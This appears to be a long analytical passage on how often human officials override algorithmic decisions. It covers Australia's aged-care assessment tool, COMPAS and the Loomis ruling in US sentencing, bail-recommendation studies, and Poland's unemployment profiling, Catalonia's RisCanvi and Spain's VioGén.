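About two months before the aged-care override ended, the Commonwealth Ombudsman argued in *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) that agencies must be willing to check automated decisions. In April 2026 the office began investigating complaints about the IAT. Critics objected that the investigation did not cover the algorithm itself, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026).

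The resulting report, published on 26 October 2026, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The report's main recommendation was that the law should let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, also wrote that the department had not understood important parts of its own legal rules and might still not understand them (Orange City Life). The department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications (UA.News, *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*).

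The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so Orange City Life's statement that many outcomes were inappropriate cannot be used as an error rate. SocialMag (2026) recounts one complaint from the report, about a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs. Her case, which concerned priority as well as care, is an example of harm but does not show how often such harm occurs.

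The Ombudsman had a stronger case against the department's claims about testing. The department cited its 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 assessments of 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, and that nobody had consulted meaningfully on the arrangement that took effect in November 2025.

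The report also found that the department had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on openness about automated decisions and on a body to audit them. The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". In October 2025 a departmental official had told colleagues that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". These descriptions can both be true, since people inside the department could read formulas that people outside it had never seen. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman thought it was still unclear whether experts could use it to reproduce a result.

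Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, is moving in the same direction. It is adopting computer-guided planning tools that generate a budget after an assessment, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*.

### Attempts to bring the override back

Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on health and aged care, introduced a bill in 2026 to let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's output on clinical grounds. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and entitle anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 to a reassessment if they believe the algorithm got it wrong. According to a Change.org petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives, though a campaigner's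 petition is weak evidence for a parliamentary vote.

The government has chosen to add exceptions rather than restore a general override. On 3 June 2026 it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. In July it announced an escalation pathway, under which assessors can refer complex cases to the department when the funding level does not seem to match the person's needs. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which supports older people in disputes about care, called this "a sensible approach" but wanted clearer routes of appeal. The Ombudsman doubted that it was enough. On 16 October the government announced a further review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027.

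In late November 2026 a Senate committee's interim report made 19 recommendations on Support at Home. One was to change the law immediately so that clinicians could override the algorithms during assessments. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, writes that an override would not fix the scoring that produced the wrong results. The government has commissioned an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms and plans to publish the findings in the first half of 2027.

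## COMPAS and other risk scores in American courts

Unlike Australia's aged-care assessors, American judges can still disregard the risk scores they receive from software. A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Many judges do disregard the scores, although COMPAS, one of the products that generate them, is often cited as an example of software that decides cases while the judge only signs off.

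COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) was designed to help corrections staff place, supervise and treat offenders. Courts began using it later. Its developer, Northpointe, was founded in 1989 by the statistician Tim Brennan and the corrections manager Dave Wells.

### What a COMPAS report gives a judge

Northpointe derives the scores from 137 questions, according to *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica. Defendants answer some of them, and the rest of the answers come from criminal records. One question asks whether a parent ever went to jail, and another asks whether the person agrees that a hungry person has a right to steal. The court receives a report showing three bars, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism (reoffending), each on a scale of 1 to 10. A separate part covers needs such as housing or drug treatment.

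A COMPAS score compares a person with a group of other offenders. A score of 9 is near the top of the scale, but it does not mean a 90 per cent chance of a new crime or indicate what sentence to impose. Mark Boessenecker, a California judge who trains colleagues in the use of risk scores, told ProPublica that a man who had molested a child every day for a year could be rated low risk because he probably had a job, while a homeless drunk would look high risk.

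An outsider can count departures from COMPAS only after choosing a rule that turns scores into sentences, and the count depends on the rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge sentences 100 people and sends 45 to prison. Thirty people score 8 or more, and 20 of them go to prison. If the rule is prison for a score of 8 or more, the judge has departed from it in 35 cases, counting the 10 high scorers who stayed out and the 25 lower scorers who went in. Sixty people score 5 or more, and 40 of them go to prison. If the rule is prison for a score of 5 or more, the judge has departed from it in only 25 cases, counting 20 high scorers who stayed out and 5 lower scorers who went in.

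Departing from a high score is not obviously a mistake. ProPublica followed more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Of those rated likely to reoffend, police arrested 61 per cent for a new crime within two years, but only 20 per cent of those predicted to commit a violent crime went on to do so. The prediction of violence was therefore wrong for most of the individuals who received it. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and its own guide for practitioners describes risk assessment as a prediction about groups. The error rate also depends on where the analyst draws the line between low and high scores. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), which reworks the same data, treats scores of 1 to 4 as low and 5 to 10 as high, and lists that breakpoint among its assumptions.

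### How the score entered Eric Loomis's sentence

The Wisconsin Supreme Court issued the best-known ruling on COMPAS, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (reprinted by FindLaw), in July 2016. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial court dismissed the other counts, but the plea agreement still allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

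The Department of Corrections attached a COMPAS assessment to its presentence report, which a judge reads before sentencing. Loomis scored high on all three risk scores. The report also carried a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The judge, Scott Horne, told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision, and the risk assessment. ProPublica reported a sentence of eight years and six months in prison. The maximum for the two charges was 17 years and six months.

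Loomis argued that the use of the score breached due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret, so he could not test its validity. The score described a group, when he was entitled to an individual sentence. It also took account of his sex. The court rejected all of this. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers that the report listed about his record, he had seen the same report as the judge, and taking sex into account made the forecasts more accurate. Judges may therefore consider a COMPAS score when they

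- divert low-risk people from prison to an alternative;
- assess whether supervision in the community would be safe and effective;
- set the terms of probation and supervision, or respond to violations.

A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the determinative factor in the decision about supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Finally, the court required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to carry written warnings:

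- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have asked whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
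- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments and not for sentencing.

Permitted and forbidden uses of the score are hard to separate. A judge may use it to help decide whether supervision would be safe, and a judge who decides it would not be will usually choose prison. One justice joined the result but wrote separately that judges may "consider" a score but may not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She complained that the court, which had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief, had not understood COMPAS.

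At a later hearing, Horne stated that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score, which had only reinforced his view of the other factors. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. But Horne had already read the report, so he could not observe what he would have decided without it, and he had a sentence to defend. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if it had contained no reference to COMPAS, so its length is not evidence of the score's influence.

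The demand for independent support is also a weak check. According to Northpointe's guide, the scores depend largely on criminal history, which judges weigh anyway. A long record raises the score, and the judge can then cite both as support. The court offered no evidence that its warnings would change any sentence. An order to verify made no difference to the students in Skitka's flight simulations, though judges have more time and training.

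### A judge who gave the opposite answer

In February 2013 Paul Zilly appeared before another Wisconsin court, in Barron County, for stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor recommended a year in the county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer agreed to a plea deal. Judge James Babler had seen that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime and a medium risk for general reoffending. He called the assessment "about as bad as it could be", overturned the deal, and imposed two years in state prison with three years of supervision.

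A public defender appealed and called Brennan as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing and did not like the idea of COMPAS being the sole evidence for a decision. Babler then cut the prison term to 18 months. According to ProPublica, he said that without COMPAS he would probably have given "one year, six months".

By the judge's own estimate, the score lengthened the sentence by a third, from 18 months to two years. That means he would have exceeded the prosecutor's recommendation even without a score, so the software would account for only half of the gap between one year and two. Babler had less reason than Horne to distort his answer, because it reflected badly on his own earlier decision. But he gave it nine months after the sentence, and after hearing the tool's inventor speak against relying on it. Neither judge could test his answer by deciding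 the case again without having seen the score. To find out how often a score changes a decision, researchers need many cases and a group of similar defendants to compare.

### Comparing defendants on either side of a cut-off

Risk tools often convert a detailed point total into a label, and economists exploit the places where the label changes. Suppose "high risk" starts at 20 points. A defendant with 19 points and one with 20 are almost equally risky, but the judge sees different words. If judges detain 40 per cent of people with 19 points and 52 per cent of people with 20, the label probably explains the difference:

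effect of the label = detention rate just above the cut-off − detention rate just below it

The method is called regression discontinuity. The estimate applies only to people near the line, and it fails if something else also changes there.

Cowgill (2018) used this kind of comparison for COMPAS in Broward County, where judges receive the scores when deciding on release before trial. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, he found that judges sometimes use the scores to guide bail decisions, and that "longer bailtime" itself affects defendants' later behaviour, including whether they reoffend. This makes the scores harder to test. If a high score keeps someone in jail longer and the extra time makes a new offence more likely, the score has helped cause the reoffending that seems to confirm it.

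In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues studied more than ten thousand Broward court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. People with low scores were much less likely to be sentenced to confinement than comparable people had been earlier, and people with high scores were much more likely to be. Confinement became rarer for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened. The sheriff's office told ProPublica that Broward does not use the scores in sentencing, but they might still have affected sentences indirectly, since detention before trial can make a conviction more likely. Something else may also have changed in the county over the same years.

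In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers compared people booked just before and just after a Texas county adopted a risk score. Release without a cash payment became more common and pretrial detention became less common, mainly for poor defendants. Violent reoffending before trial did not increase, but they found suggestive evidence of a small rise in non-violent offences.

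Virginia uses a different tool in felony sentencing. In 2014 judges there sent nearly half of the non-violent defendants assessed with it to alternatives to prison. Economists found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, and over time judges appeared to use the scores less. Judges also remained lenient with young defendants despite their high predicted risk. These departures should not be counted as mistakes, because a sentence serves purposes other than preventing new crimes. A judge may think that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment even if he is more likely to offend again.

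### Bail tools that recommend a decision

Before trial, the judge's task is narrower, and the software, unlike COMPAS, often converts its scores into a recommendation to release or detain. Researchers can then count how often judges depart from it without making up their own rule for which decision a score recommends.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a working paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), gives the most detailed count. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in an unnamed large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool adds up points for factors such as age, prior convictions and pending charges. It then shows the judge two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new criminal activity. A 6 for new criminal activity always produces a recommendation to detain.

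| Advice | Share of cases | How often the final outcome differed | Departures per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, with or without check-ins | 84% | 12% | about 10 |
| Detain | 16% | 54% | about 9 |
| All cases | 100% | 18% | about 18 |

(The last column does not add up exactly because of rounding.)

An override in this table is not always a judge's deliberate choice. The researchers counted defendants as released if they left jail at any point before trial, and as detained otherwise. If the tool advises release and the judge sets money bail, the case counts as following the advice when the defendant pays and as a harsh override when the defendant cannot, even though the judge may have made the same decision in both cases. The researchers defend this classification by arguing that high bail usually serves to detain people, but some of the recorded departures may still reflect poverty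 more than disagreement with the tool.

The judges often departed from the advice even though they worked quickly. They generally decided before the hearing, based on the written report, and the hearing took place by video link from the jail and usually lasted less than five minutes.

Besides the risk score, judges could receive advice from a pretrial services officer, who could recommend an override with a supervisor's approval. Officers recommended overrides in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always towards detention.

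The release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the algorithm's recommendation switched from release to detention. On the simplest reading, the switch changed the outcome for about 14 in 100 defendants near that threshold. By the definition used for the other systems, the advice influenced outcomes but did not decide them in practice.

### How the judges came out worse than the algorithm

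Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. "Worse" has a specific meaning here. By law, these judges could consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, which means missing a required court date or being arrested again before the case ends. The measure is therefore

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

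A positive difference means the judge did worse than the algorithm. The two must have the same release rate because a strict judge can keep misconduct low by releasing few people. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the fair comparison is with the 80 whom the algorithm scores as least risky. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but wants to release fewer people gets a difference of zero, however often the judge overrides the algorithm.

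The judge detained some of the 80 people the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows what they would have done if free. The researchers solved this by using the court's rota, which assigns judges almost at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place. For everyone below a given risk score, they compared each judge's release rate with the rate of misconduct among those released. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges who release 80 per cent of this group see misconduct in 14 per cent of releases, and judges who release 90 per cent see it in 15 per cent. Extending the line to a release rate of 100 per cent gives 16 per cent, an estimate for the whole group, including those whom some judges would have detained. Repeating this at different score cut-offs gives a benchmark for each judge's release rate.

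The judges' misconduct rate was on average 2.4 percentage points above the benchmark, or 15 per cent of the average rate. Nearly 70 per cent of judges did no better than chance in their overrides. These percentages are corrected for luck and describe the judges as a group. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify which ones belong to the 90 per cent.

The result depends on the extrapolation and on the definition of misconduct. The researchers tried other extrapolation methods, counted missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests separately, and analyzed defendants by race, age and charge. The results were similar. The outcome measures are still cruder than the word "misconduct" suggests. Associated Press (2019) described a defendant in Dane County, Wisconsin, named Armstrong, who missed a 10 a.m. sentencing hearing and arrived that afternoon, blaming a scheduling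 mix-up. The judge cancelled the arrest warrant he had prepared, but a dataset could record Armstrong's absence that morning as a failure to appear.

The comparison is also between judges who had the algorithm's advice and the algorithm alone, so it does not show how the same judges would have decided without the tool. A randomised trial can show this, because chance determines which cases reach the court with a score. Dane County has hosted such a trial of its tool, the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine risk factors. The cases without a score show how judges decide unaided across the group, though not how they would have decided any single defendant's case.

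### What the other 10 per cent of judges did

The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues found that these high-skill judges departed from its advice about as often as the low-skill judges, at similar points on the risk scale, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The judges' departure rates therefore do not show which of them improved on the advice.

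The difference between high-skill and low-skill judges seems to come from information that the judges saw but the algorithm did not use, such as a full description of the charges, the defendant's address, and any aggravating factors the pretrial officer had noted. Low-skill judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors, which predict more. They set money bail more often, whereas high-skill judges were more likely to order drug treatment or mental-health counselling. In a survey, high-skill judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while low-skill judges attached far more to demographic factors such as race.

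Low-skill judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a different defendant who was free before trial was arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain low-risk people. Their release rate had fallen by about 12 percentage points two work periods later, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary of the same research. Misconduct among released defendants did not detectably change, so the extra detention had no visible benefit.

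Experience, political affiliation and demographics did not distinguish the two groups, though the high-skill judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would probably reduce misconduct overall, but it would also block the few judges whose overrides are useful. The data cannot reliably identify those judges. The researchers suggest training judges to focus on relevant facts that the algorithm omits.

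### Separating the recommendation from the score

A judge who follows a bail tool may be responding to its risk forecast or to its recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the two using a change in Kentucky's rules. Judges there could already see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, without changing how risk was calculated.

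High-risk defendants received no new recommendation, so they serve as a control group:

effect = (change in lenient bail for low and moderate risk) − (change in lenient bail for high risk)

Suppose, with invented figures, that lenient bail rose from 40 to 62 per cent in the first group and from 20 to 22 per cent in the second. The first group's rise was 20 points larger, which is 50 per cent of its starting rate and matches Albright's estimate. A second method compares defendants just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. It subtracts the gap between them before the change from the gap afterwards, which removes any difference that was already there. This method gave an effect of about 40 per cent.

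Some of this change may be due to the score itself, because the new policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. To estimate how many had, Albright compared how judges responded before and after June 2011 to the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The comparison suggested that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After adjusting for the rest, the recommendation alone raised the use of lenient bail by 30 to 40 per cent for cases near the line. It also raised it by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whose low risk any judge could see without software.

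Albright favours the explanation that a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. The evidence fits this account, since judges already had a forecast without the recommendation, but it does not rule out others. Judges may have read the recommendation as a statement of what the state now wanted, or may have found a default easier to apply in a decision that takes minutes.

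Older research on sentencing guidelines, which suggest a range of punishments, shows a similar effect when the advice is wrong. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), cited by Albright, studied cases in which the recommended sentence had been miscalculated. Recommendations that were mistakenly high or low shifted the sentences judges imposed, so the judges evidently did not catch all the errors. Studies of mistakes in real cases are much rarer in this literature than studies of errors planted in a laboratory.

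It is less certain whether such effects last. The economist Megan Stevenson, who studied the Kentucky reform first, found that its effects faded. Albright's data cover 2011 to 2013, soon after the change. The American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, reported that some judges follow a tool's recommendations most of the time and others only rarely. It concluded that reforms meant to reduce incarceration may therefore have little or no effect.

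### Departures towards detention

An overall departure rate combines departures towards detention with departures towards release. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges departed from detention advice at a far higher rate than from release advice. But the tool advised release in most cases, so slightly more departures were towards detention. Among defendants whom the tool recommended for release, those whom judges detained were more often non-white, homeless, without a listed telephone, or resident in another state than the rest. They also had more prior arrests and convictions, so these differences alone do not show discrimination.

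In Kentucky, judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones, according to slides Albright prepared for an earlier version of the paper. Hell Gate, a local news site, reported similar findings from a study of New York City judges between 2021 and 2023. The judges often did not follow the city's release tool, and they deviated from it more for Black and Hispanic people. Among people charged with violent felonies whom the tool recommended for release, judges set bail for Black defendants at a rate 51 per cent higher than for white defendants. This relative difference does not show how common bail was in either group, and cases within one class of charge can differ in ways that affect a judge's decision.

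Even if judges always followed the scores, racial disparity would remain, because some of it may be in the scores themselves. In Broward County, ProPublica found that 44.9 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a higher-risk label, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0 per cent of Black defendants and 47.7 per cent of white defendants had received a lower-risk label. Judges who departed from the labels could correct some of these errors but also add others.

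### Do judges rubber-stamp COMPAS?

The argument that COMPAS decides in practice rests on judges who cited the scores when they passed sentence, Babler's admission, and Cowgill's evidence from Broward's bail hearings. This evidence supports the claim that the scores influence judges, but it doesn't show that judges routinely accept them. At sentencing, COMPAS doesn't recommend a sentence that a judge could simply approve.

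Broward also provides some evidence against the claim. John Hurley, the judge who oversaw most of the county's pretrial release hearings, said that the scores had helped him when he was new but that he had not relied on them "in a couple years". Like Horne's statement, this is self-report. ProPublica found only a slight correlation between higher scores and longer detention before trial, which could arise because people with high scores may also be poorer and less able to pay bail.

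One of Hurley's cases shows how hard it is to tell from a single decision whether a score influenced the judge. Brisha Borden, who was 18, and her friend Sade Jones took a child's bicycle and scooter, then dropped them when a woman ran after the pair. The software rated Borden high risk, with a score of 8, and Jones medium risk. The recommended bond for each was $0, but Hurley set both at $1,000. He did not remember the case or whether the scores had influenced him. The scores might have made him harsher towards both women, but the difference between their scores did not lead to different bonds.

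The frequent overrides in bail studies are the strongest evidence against the view that judges generally defer to risk scores. But those studies cover tools other than COMPAS, and bail is a decision in which the law allows only one aim. Under Wisconsin's corrections guidance, quoted in the Loomis ruling, staff are expected to disagree with a computed risk level in about 10 per cent of cases. This is an expected rate rather than a measured one, and it applies to the risk level, not the sentence, much like the overrides available to staff who use Spain's prison and police scores.

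There is no departure rate for COMPAS at sentencing, and the catch rate would be even harder to establish, because a person in prison has little chance to prove a high score wrong. The independent baseline would be easier to establish. Wisconsin could ask a sample of judges to write down a provisional sentence before they open the COMPAS pages of the presentence report, and then compare it with the sentence they impose.

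## Three European tools that staff almost never overruled

In the bail study from the mid-Atlantic city, the outcome differed from the tool's advice in 18 per cent of cases. Published rates for three European tools are about 5 per cent or lower. Poland's labour offices used a questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups. Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to rate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, and police in most of Spain use VioGén to rate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. All three tools use a fixed formula to turn answers into a group or risk level, and none uses machine learning.

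### How Poland profiled the unemployed

The Polish labour ministry introduced its scoring system in May 2014, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. A clerk interviewed each unemployed person at a computer. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to choose each answer from a fixed list. The list for the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options, according to an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) describes how the software gave each answer between 0 and 8 points and assigned a profile from the result.

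The profile determined which programmes a person could get, such as job placement, vocational training, an apprenticeship or an activation allowance. HIIG reports that 2 per cent of the unemployed were in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III. Officials justified the tool as a standard assessment that would make spending more efficient, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that the tool excluded many people from labour-market programmes and left them no right of appeal.

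Clerks could replace the proposed profile with another, but reportedly did so in about 0.6 per cent of cases. This is an administrative figure, not an auditor's finding.

Accounts of the scheme attribute the low rate to lack of time, fear of having to justify a change to superiors, and trust in the computer's objectivity. Only the last of these is automation bias. A clerk who is short of time may accept a result they doubt. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), which combined several methods, likewise found that policy, the organisation of the office, professional norms and the technology all shaped the clerks' oversight.

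The low rate is not reassuring, because the profiles were unsound. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. The data on the unemployed were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, misconceived its central variable, and fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analyses.

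The study does not translate these faults into a share of wrong profiles, but a departure rate still sets a ceiling on the catch rate:

highest possible catch rate = departure rate ÷ share of advice that is wrong

Clerks changed 0.6 per cent of profiles, so they caught at most 6 per cent of the errors if one profile in ten was wrong, and at most 60 per cent if one in 100 was.

A legal challenge ended the scheme. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, had examined it using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. It asked for a right of appeal and for rules set in generally binding law instead of internal regulations. In June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled, in a case brought by the national human rights commissioner, that the data collected for profiling had to be defined by statute, not by ministerial regulation. The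 ruling concerned the legal basis of the data, not how rarely clerks intervened. Profiling ended in 2019, which GISWatch counts as a successful human rights intervention. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) later traced further discrepancies between the law and the algorithm officials built from it.

### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

RisCanvi, Catalan for "risk change", informs decisions about short leave from prison, transfers between prisons and parole, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. It is also used when prisoners apply for the open regime, Pascual (2021) reported in *RisCanvi* for the newspaper El País. Catalan law requires a risk assessment before a prisoner's definitive release.

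Psychologists, social workers and other staff interview each inmate every six months and enter their findings. A 10-item short version covers most prisoners. Staff use the full 43-item version for violent offenders, for anyone the short version rates as high risk, and whenever they think it necessary. The program gives a low, medium or high risk rating for each of several outcomes, including violent reoffending, self-harm and breaking the terms of leave.

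About 100 staff members act as validators. They compare the computed level with the information their colleagues entered and settle the final rating. They do not have to agree with the program, and AlgorithmWatch's account mentions no limit on whether they can raise or lower the level. Jordi Camps, an official at the Catalan justice department, said that the computed and final ratings matched "in 95% of cases, if not more". His estimate implies a departure rate of at most about 5 per cent, which is consistent with the often-quoted figure of about 3 per cent. He did not give the number of cases or the period covered.

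Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because staff have already used their judgement in the interview. If an interviewer marks an inmate's addiction as a serious problem, the computed level reflects that opinion, and a validator who agrees with the level may be agreeing with the interviewer. Validators also see the computed level before making their decision, so their agreement doesn't show what level they would have chosen without it.

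An inmate would find it very difficult to appeal against the output itself. Judges treat the prison administration as the decision-maker, even when its staff have confirmed the computed level.

### How often RisCanvi is wrong

An official report from 2014 gave RisCanvi a sensitivity of 77 per cent and a specificity of 57 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of people who reoffended whom the tool had rated medium or high, and specificity is the share of people who did not reoffend whom it had rated low. (AlgorithmWatch's explanation of sensitivity has this the wrong way round.) An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82 per cent of the tool's predictions of reoffending were wrong. Together the three figures imply that about 11 per cent of the people in the data reoffended. For 1,000 people, that gives approximately:

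| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high | 84 | 383 | 467 |
| Rated low | 25 | 508 | 533 |
| Total | 109 | 891 | 1,000 |

The tool does separate people by risk. About 5 per cent of those it rated low reoffended, compared with 18 per cent of the others. But the outcome contradicted 408 of the 1,000 ratings. If validators changed 50 ratings, the most that Camps's estimate allows, they could have corrected at most 12 per cent of the 408. No validator could have corrected nearly all of them, because nobody can know in advance which medium-risk inmates will not reoffend. The researcher who calculated the 82 per cent also thought that RisCanvi predicted about as well as similar tools elsewhere. Catalonia has since adjusted the cut-off points to reduce false alarms, so the table describes an older version.

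Dribia Data Research's audit *Informe Tiresias* (2024), held in the justice department's archive, tested the tool's algorithms for five kinds of risk and proposed improvements to the formulas and their transparency. According to Euronews (2024), a separate audit described the exact calculations as "opaque" and found that frontline staff were confused about how the tool determined the final risk. Staff who do not understand how the tool sets a risk level have little basis for challenging a result unless it looks odd.

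*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites work showing that assessments are most accurate when trained professionals follow a structured method and can overrule the model. In focus groups, professionals who use RisCanvi did not want a fully automated system, but they valued the tool for training, consistency and checking difficult cases.

A departure rate leaves out prisoners who have no valid assessment, and this missing advice may be a bigger problem than accepted advice. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 (79 per cent) had no valid assessment at the time, either because staff had not yet done one or because the last one had expired after six months.

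### VioGén and the rule that officers may only raise a level

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman makes a complaint, a police officer marks 35 indicators as present or absent, such as the use of a weapon, recent threats or the aggressor's suicidal thoughts. The software weights the answers and adds them up. In an earlier version, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), a total of 21.886 or less meant low risk or below, and anything higher meant at least medium risk. The designers chose the cutoffs so that few women in danger would be placed at the lowest level, but they also took police capacity into account, so that the number of women at each level would suit the resources available to protect them.

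Women at the higher levels can get patrols near their home, a place in a shelter and police monitoring of the aggressor, while those at the lower levels mainly get follow-up calls.

Officers could raise the automatic result when they had information that made this advisable, according to Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), the interior ministry's guide for police. They could not lower it. The guide's sentence allowing them to raise it does not mention written reasons or a supervisor's approval.

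An officer who thought a level was too high therefore had to leave it in place, and the case counted as acceptance. Since 2019 a second formula in the software, the H-Scale, has also checked cases that the main formula rates medium or lower for signs that a killing may occur, and it can raise their level. These increases do not count as departures because officers do not make them.

The designers had a reason to prefer false alarms to missed cases. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book on the system, argues that a false alarm does little harm to the accused man's rights because police measures centre on the victim. It calls a high rate of missed cases in the low-risk categories unacceptable.

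### Where the 95 per cent comes from

Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reports that officers kept the automatic level in 95 per cent of cases, citing a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also refers to a 2014 study. A New York Times investigation, reprinted as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), attributes "about 95%" to officials. The officials may have been repeating the old number or reporting a newer count. The 2014 work predates the revisions of 2016 and 2019, which changed the questionnaire and added the H-Scale, so it can't show how often officers depart from the current system.

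In one passage, Eticas also misstates the figure, writing that 95 per cent of police officers chose not to alter the score. The 95 per cent is the share of cases in which officers left the score unchanged.

Eticas had asked the ministry for access since 2018 and offered a free, confidential internal audit, which never took place. It then audited the system from outside, using public records of 1,000 killings by partners and interviews with women, lawyers and support organisations. According to its report, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, four in five of the women reported problems with VioGén, and 35 per cent knew their own risk score. Eticas worked with a foundation that supports survivors, so these women may not be typical. But they are among the few people who could have noticed a wrong risk level, and most did not know theirs.

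### Women killed after a low rating

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid reported her husband to police near Madrid after he had beaten her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack. VioGén rated her at low risk, and the police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later he killed her. Neighbours who had heard her screams told the Times that police had not interviewed them. Police had also not interviewed administrators at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble. Hemid was tired during questioning and wanted to go home. An officer with more information might have marked more indicators, and the software could then have rated her at higher risk without any override.

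The Times found judicial reports that gave the risk scores of 98 women killed by partners or former partners. VioGén had rated 55 of them, or 56 per cent, at negligible or low risk. The interior ministry declined to disclose the scores of all 247 women killed after an assessment since 2007. It said that homicide victims' scores do not give an accurate picture of the system, because some women were killed more than a year after their first assessment and others were killed by a different partner. It also said that homicide was so rare that it was difficult to predict. The 247 women are about 0.03 per cent of the 814,000 who had reported violence.

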